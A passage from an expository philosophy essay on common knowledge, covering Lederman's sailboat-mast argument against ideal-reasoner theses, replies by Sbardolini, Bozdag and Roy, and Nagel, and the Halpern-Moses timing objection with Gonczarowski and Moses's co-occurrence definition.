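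Recent experiments suggest how people manage in practice. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave 60 participants stories about Edward and Sally. In one version, the two are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it. Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had particular thoughts about the crash and about what Sally knew. When the crash was public, their average certainty that Edward thought it had happened was 88 out of 100. For his thoughts about Sally, average certainty fell only from 76 at two layers of knowledge to 73 at six.

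The participants then saw a thought with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and chose which of three commentators they agreed with. The first said that Edward and Sally had the knowledge no matter how many layers were added, the second said that they lacked it, and the third said that there was no way to tell. In the public version, 63 per cent agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23 per cent when only one of the two characters knew about the other's knowledge. In a second study, in which 57 participants saw cartoons of a coffee spill, the figure was 90 per cent when the spill was public and 18 per cent when each character had seen it in private.

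People also make mistakes about the layers. In the second study, participants rated deep beliefs at 30 to 36 in the private version, where the correct answer was zero. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when designing the study, and the third noticed it. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people keep track of a few layers and otherwise rely on a sense that an event is publicly evident. This fits well with Gilbert's second clause, which requires only that people know a matter is open. But the experiments measure what people judge to be justified, and their judgement about 18 layers could be wrong.

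Most theorists respond to the finite-minds objection by falling back on a thesis about ideal reasoners, which Gilbert came closest to stating. It says that if it is public among a group of people that they reason perfectly, then whatever else is public among them is also common knowledge. If this is true, only limited reasoning can prevent ordinary people from having common knowledge of what is public. According to Lederman, the accounts of Lewis, Harman, Heal, Milgrom, Clark and Marshall, and Barwise all imply this thesis or a close variant. A single counterexample with ideal reasoners would therefore be a problem for nearly all theorists.

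### The sailboat game

Lederman's counterexample is a game show. Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners, and each has a button. They can clearly see each other's faces and the stage. The hosts first bring out a test boat, a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a boat chosen at random from a collection of various sizes. If the new mast is taller than the test boat's and both players press, each wins $1,000. If both press and the new mast is not taller, each pays $100. A player who presses alone also pays $100. On this occasion, the new mast is 300 cm tall.

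The mast is obviously taller than the test, and this seems as public as anything could be. Lederman argues that it is nevertheless not common knowledge. His argument has three premises, given here with a margin of 10 cm:

- **Reasoning:** each player knows whatever follows from what they know, at least as far as the argument requires.
- **No known illusion:** if the mast looks r cm tall to a player, that player cannot rule out that it is r cm tall.
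- **Ignorance of the other:** if the mast looks r cm tall to one player, that player cannot rule out that it looks r − 10 cm tall to the other.

Before the game, the hosts teach the players these facts about eyesight and announce that both players are ideal reasoners. The premises are therefore public, and by the thesis they are common knowledge. Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman.

| Step | What follows |
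|---|---|
| 1 | Roman cannot rule out that it looks 290 cm to Columba |
| 2 | Roman cannot rule out that Columba cannot rule out that it looks 280 cm to Roman |
| 3 | The same with one more layer: 270 cm to Columba |
| 10 | With ten layers: 200 cm to Roman |
| 20 | With twenty layers: 100 cm to Roman |
| 21 | With twenty-one layers: the mast **is** 100 cm tall |

Step 2 relies on Roman knowing that the third premise applies to Columba. He knows that if the mast looks 290 cm to her, she cannot rule out that it looks 280 cm to him. If he knew that she could rule this out, he could infer that the mast does not look 290 cm to her. But by step 1 he cannot rule out that it does, so for all he knows, she cannot rule out that it looks 280 cm to him. Each later step repeats this reasoning one level deeper in what each knows about the other's knowledge. The last step uses the premise about illusions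 to get from how the mast looks to how tall it is.

A 100 cm mast is not taller than the test, so level 21 of mutual knowledge that the mast is taller does not hold. But the thesis implies that every level holds, because it is public that the mast is taller. So if the three premises are public too, the thesis is false.

The size of the margin affects only the number of steps. Lederman uses 3 per cent of the apparent height, which brings 300 cm down to about 97 cm in 37 steps, so level 38 fails. With a margin of one millimetre, it would take 2,000 steps to reach 100 cm. He chose 3 per cent because experiments on similar tasks suggest that when two objects differ by this much, people judge correctly which is taller about 80 per cent of the time. That is too unreliable for knowledge, just as one does not know that a coin weighted 80 per cent towards heads will land heads.

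Lederman also offers a version for readers who distrust talk of a mast "looking 300 cm tall". In it, both players write down an estimate of the mast's height. Neither can rule out that the other has written a number one centimetre lower, so the same chain follows.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson had already argued that knowledge needs a margin for error. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, gives the example of someone who sees that an object is more than a metre tall. She knows this only if she would also have been right about an object of slightly different height. Knowing that she knows requires a further margin, so each added layer of knowledge is harder to reach, even within one mind. Defenders of K4, the principle that whoever knows something knows that they know it, reject this argument. They cannot reject Lederman's argument on the same grounds, because his steps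 always go from one player's mind to the other's. He constructs a model in which his premises hold and both players satisfy K4.

### Why the other definitions do not escape

The fixed point, Barwise's shared situation, and a public event that entails p each produce every finite level of mutual knowledge, so if level 21 fails, none of them is present. One can also see this for a shared environment without counting levels.

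Suppose that E is a shared environment for the proposition that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Since E holds, Roman knows E, so E is true in every state he cannot rule out, including one in which the mast looks 290 cm to Columba. Columba knows E in that state, so E is also true in a state in which the mast looks 280 cm to Roman. After twenty steps, E is true in a state in which the mast looks 100 cm to Roman. He knows E there too, but he cannot rule out that the mast is 100 cm tall, so E is true in a state where it is 100 cm tall. This contradicts the assumption that E entails that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

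Gilbert's smooth reasoners do no better, because their perception is as inexact as that of the actual people. Their mutual knowledge breaks down at level 21, so the height of the mast is not open* to Roman and Columba.

Lederman traces the appeal of the shared scene to examples such as a street carnival, which looks like a carnival to everyone despite small differences in appearance. But he thinks the argument also applies to these examples. If width, curvature and colour vary along with height, the chain can lead to a state in which the players see only a large piece of canvas hanging from a pole. Small changes in pitch and volume can similarly lead from a spoken announcement to animal noises. In the most extreme version, Roman looks slightly greyer and lumpier at each step, until he looks like a rock. Because rocks know nothing, at some level the players cannot even rule out that Roman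 knows nothing, and above that level they have no mutual knowledge at all.

These extensions require more than the argument about the mast does. They need an unbroken series of appearances from a man to a rock, with no interruption from anything the players remember, hear or touch. Lederman replies that all the senses together are still somewhat imprecise, and that an argument could exploit this with a long enough series of small changes. He acknowledges that people rarely, if ever, have public information about the limits of their own perception, so the arguments do not prove that nobody ever has common knowledge. Still, it would be odd if Roman and Columba had common knowledge about the mast and lost it when the hosts taught them about eyesight.

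### Denying that the players are ignorant of each other

Even if people sometimes know that a thing does not look slightly different to someone else, that is not enough to stop the argument. If Roman can rule out that the mast looks 290 cm to Columba but not that it looks 299 cm, the chain continues in smaller steps. To stop it, there would have to be a range of appearances that includes 300 cm, excludes 100 cm and everything below, and is such that anyone to whom the mast looked a height within the range would know that it also looked a height within the range to the other player. In other words, there would have to be a public event about how the mast looks. Nothing about ordinary eyesight suggests where the edge of this range would be.

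Sbardolini accepts the argument for ordinary people but not for ideally rational ones, who he thinks know one another's minds. When the mast looks 300 cm tall to one such person, she knows that it does not look 290 cm tall to another. The third premise is then false for ideally rational people, and they can have common knowledge.

Sbardolini saves the thesis by changing what "ideal" means. Lederman's players draw every conclusion they need, but they learn about each other through ordinary, inexact perception. Sbardolini's people also have knowledge of other minds that reasoning alone could not provide. The original thesis was attractive because it implied that only limited reasoning keeps us from having common knowledge, which Sbardolini and Lederman both reject.

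He keeps such people in the theory because they explain how coordination is possible at all. He illustrates the gap between them and us with the electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. In the version Lederman describes, a coin toss decides which of two games Row and Column will play. A player who chooses A always gets 0. A player who chooses B loses 2, unless the second game has come up and both choose B, in which case each wins 1. Only Row sees the coin. If the second game comes up, Row's computer sends a message to Column's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one goes missing.

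If the players are commonly certain of each other's rationality, they both choose A however many messages arrive. Choosing B would be rational only if they had common knowledge of the game. Adding levels of knowledge therefore never brings the players closer to what they would do with common knowledge, and Sbardolini concludes that people with common knowledge are not a simplified picture of people with many levels. Lederman instead doubts the assumption of common certainty, because choosing B after several messages seems reasonable and the assumption rules it out. He also notes that the players need not always choose A if the exchange must stop after some fixed number of messages, as real exchanges do.

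### Do Lewis's reasons survive?

Bozdag and Roy accept that the players' mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than the test fails at some level, so the players do not have the whole hierarchy. Bozdag and Roy hold that this fact about the mast is still public, because it is common knowledge in Lewis's sense. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 290 cm tall, but he may still have reason to believe that it is 300 cm. The chain of possibilities that the players cannot rule out can therefore run down to 100 cm and below, while they have reason to believe at every level that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

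They support this with a model that starts from a state in which the mast is 300 cm tall and branches to states in which it is 290 or 310 cm, then 280 or 320 cm, and so on. The branches represent what the players cannot rule out. The players' reasons to believe depend only on the central state, so at every level they have reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall. Both claims are true in the model, which proves that the claims are consistent.

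The reply needs a shared basis, a state of affairs that gives both players reason to believe that it holds and that the other has reason to believe this too. Bozdag and Roy "simply take for granted" that the players' clear view of the stage and of each other provides one. They also assume that this basis indicates that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and that the players share standards of reasoning. Lewis's derivation needs exactly these assumptions, so the levels of reason to believe follow. The model does not test the assumptions, because it builds in the reasons at every level instead of deriving them from a basis. It also gives the players reason at every level to believe that the mast is exactly 300 cm tall. If such reasons are enough to make something public, the exact height is public too, although nobody would say it is out in the open that the mast is 300 cm tall and not 299.

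One version of the argument in Lederman's paper makes the assumed basis a serious issue. He holds that his premises are at least as plausible with "justifiedly believe" in place of "know". Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. He has no good reason to believe that it looks more than 299 cm tall to Columba, since it could easily look a little shorter to her. If each step lowers the height by one centimetre, the chain reaches 100 cm after 200 steps. One more step gives a level at which the players lack reason to believe that the mast is taller than the test.

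Bozdag and Roy make the margins public in a weaker form, in which the players have common reason to believe that each has reason to place the mast within a certain range. This is compatible with their also having reason to believe that the mast is exactly 300 cm. Lederman's version concerns what the players *lack* reason to believe. If they also have common reason to believe that they lack these reasons, and reasons combine as ordinary logic requires, then the mast cannot have a basis that satisfies Lewis's conditions. The dispute is therefore about whether such a basis exists.

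A follower of Lewis can still reply that Roman might reason directly from "this is in plain view" to "she has reason to believe it too", by an inductive rule that ignores exact appearances. The hosts' lesson about eyesight would support other conclusions, and he might not be entitled to keep combining those with the conclusions from this rule indefinitely. This is a reasonable description of how people think, but it gives up a principle about combining reasons that the existing formal versions of Lewis's account mostly keep.

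Probability offers a systematic way to give up that principle. If believing something means finding it at least 90 per cent likely, someone can believe each of two things without believing both together, so the chain of reasoning may fail. Lederman replies that the results that make this kind of common belief useful assume common certainty about other things, such as the payoffs of a game and the players' rationality. If people can be commonly certain of those, they could also be commonly certain of the facts about eyesight. The argument then shows that they lack even common 90 per cent belief about the mast. If they can't be commonly certain of such things, the results don't apply to them. They might still have probabilistic common belief, but its defenders would need a new argument that it matters.

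### Pressing the button anyway

Whatever one concludes about the levels, Roman and Columba should obviously press their buttons. Lederman points out that Roman needs to know only that the mast is taller than the test and that Columba will press. He can know the second from experience, because people usually do their part when a pattern of actions is obviously best for everyone, just as they avoid walking into each other on the street.

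One could describe the relevant situations as those with four levels of mutual knowledge, which the sailboat argument does not rule out. Lederman thinks people more often look at the object, check that the other person is looking too, and act on these simpler cues. He therefore doubts that the standard examples of public information share any interesting psychological feature.

Nagel objects that this leaves each kind of case in need of its own explanation. She proposes instead that a group has common knowledge when its members are united in a single state of knowing, much as one person combines sight and touch. Eye contact and conversation bring this about. In conversation, the speaker offers something for joint attention, and the listener's small signals settle whether the pair accepts it. Nagel argues that a group defined by the hierarchy can never know more than its weakest member, whereas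 people who work together can do better than their best member could alone. Her account does not build common knowledge out of layers of individual knowledge, so the failure of level 21 is not evidence against it.

### Two people never learn anything at the same instant

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses published the timing objection in 1990, and Lederman describes his own argument as an elaboration of their idea. The objection applies to every account that makes common knowledge a public event. While p is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, and nobody can know this before it is true. So everyone must learn it at the same instant, when p becomes common knowledge.

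Yannai Gonczarowski and Moses, in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, illustrate the difficulty with a message that is certain to arrive but may take either one second or two. Suppose Carla sends Dan the answer "yes", and he does not know when she sent it. Two seconds later, she knows that he has it. But it may have only just arrived, in which case Dan thinks she might have sent it one second ago and not yet know that he has it. After three seconds, she knows that he knows that she knows that he has it. Each further second adds another round of "Carla knows that Dan knows". There are 59 rounds after a minute, and the number remains finite however long they wait.

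Comparing two histories proves that Carla and Dan never gain common knowledge. In the first, the message takes one second. In the second, it takes two seconds, but Dan's watch is one second slow, so it shows the same time when the message arrives as in the first. Carla cannot tell the histories apart. Dan's experience at any moment in the second history is the same as his experience one second earlier in the first.

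Suppose that Carla's answer became common knowledge at exactly noon in the first history. At noon in the second history, Carla's experience is the same as it was then, so she knows that the answer is common knowledge. But Dan's experience is the same as it was one second before noon in the first history, when the answer was not yet common knowledge, so he does not know that it is. This is a contradiction, because when something is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is.

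Gonczarowski and Moses prove that if two people communicate through signals with uncertain delays, nothing new ever becomes common knowledge between them, however many signals they exchange. This would apply to everything said in a video meeting, since internet delays vary, and even to a handshake, because each person's brain takes a slightly uncertain time to register it. Clark and Marshall's co-presence has the same problem, since two people at a café table do not notice each other at exactly the same instant.

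The objection depends on measuring time finely. In the muddy children puzzle, everyone answers in rounds, and within such a model they do learn things simultaneously. Using a coarser clock because milliseconds are irrelevant to a handshake would only hide the differences in when people learn something, just as rounding the height of the mast to the nearest metre would hide the differences between Roman's view and Columba's.

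Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition instead. For each person, they choose an event that the person always recognises when it happens. Here the events are Carla's sending the message and Dan's receiving it. Level 1 holds when both events happen at some time in the actual history and each person knows that p whenever their own event happens. Level 2 requires each person to know, when their own event happens, that level 1 holds, and so on. If all these levels hold, the answer is common knowledge between Carla as she sends it and Dan as he receives it.

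They do hold in this case. When Carla sends the message, she knows that Dan will receive it, and when he receives it, he knows that she sent it. Gonczarowski and Moses call two events co-occurring if, in every possible history, either both happen or neither does, regardless of the delay between them. A pigeon that takes seven or eight hours to deliver a note creates this kind of common knowledge just as a phone does, as long as it always arrives.

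Gonczarowski and Moses use an example of two generals to show that the new definition can guide action. The generals want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are good, and each needs at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends a messenger, who is certain to arrive after one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. If they waited for common knowledge in the old sense, they would still be waiting at sundown. But it is reasonable for the first to start preparing as she sends the messenger, and for the second to start when the messenger arrives. At those two moments they have common knowledge in the new sense. Gonczarowski and Moses also prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for the new definition.

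The new definition does not help when messages can go missing. In the concert example, A may never receive B's message, so sending and receiving do not co-occur. The same is true of the electronic mail game. The new definition also does not help with the sailboat, because it coincides with the old one when what people know does not change over time. Roman and Columba can stare at the mast for as long as they like without learning exactly how it looks to each other.

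It also requires events that people always recognise. A message arriving on a phone comes close. But noticing a friend across a café may be gradual, and if Ann cannot always tell whether Ben has noticed her enough, a chain like the one about the mast can start again.
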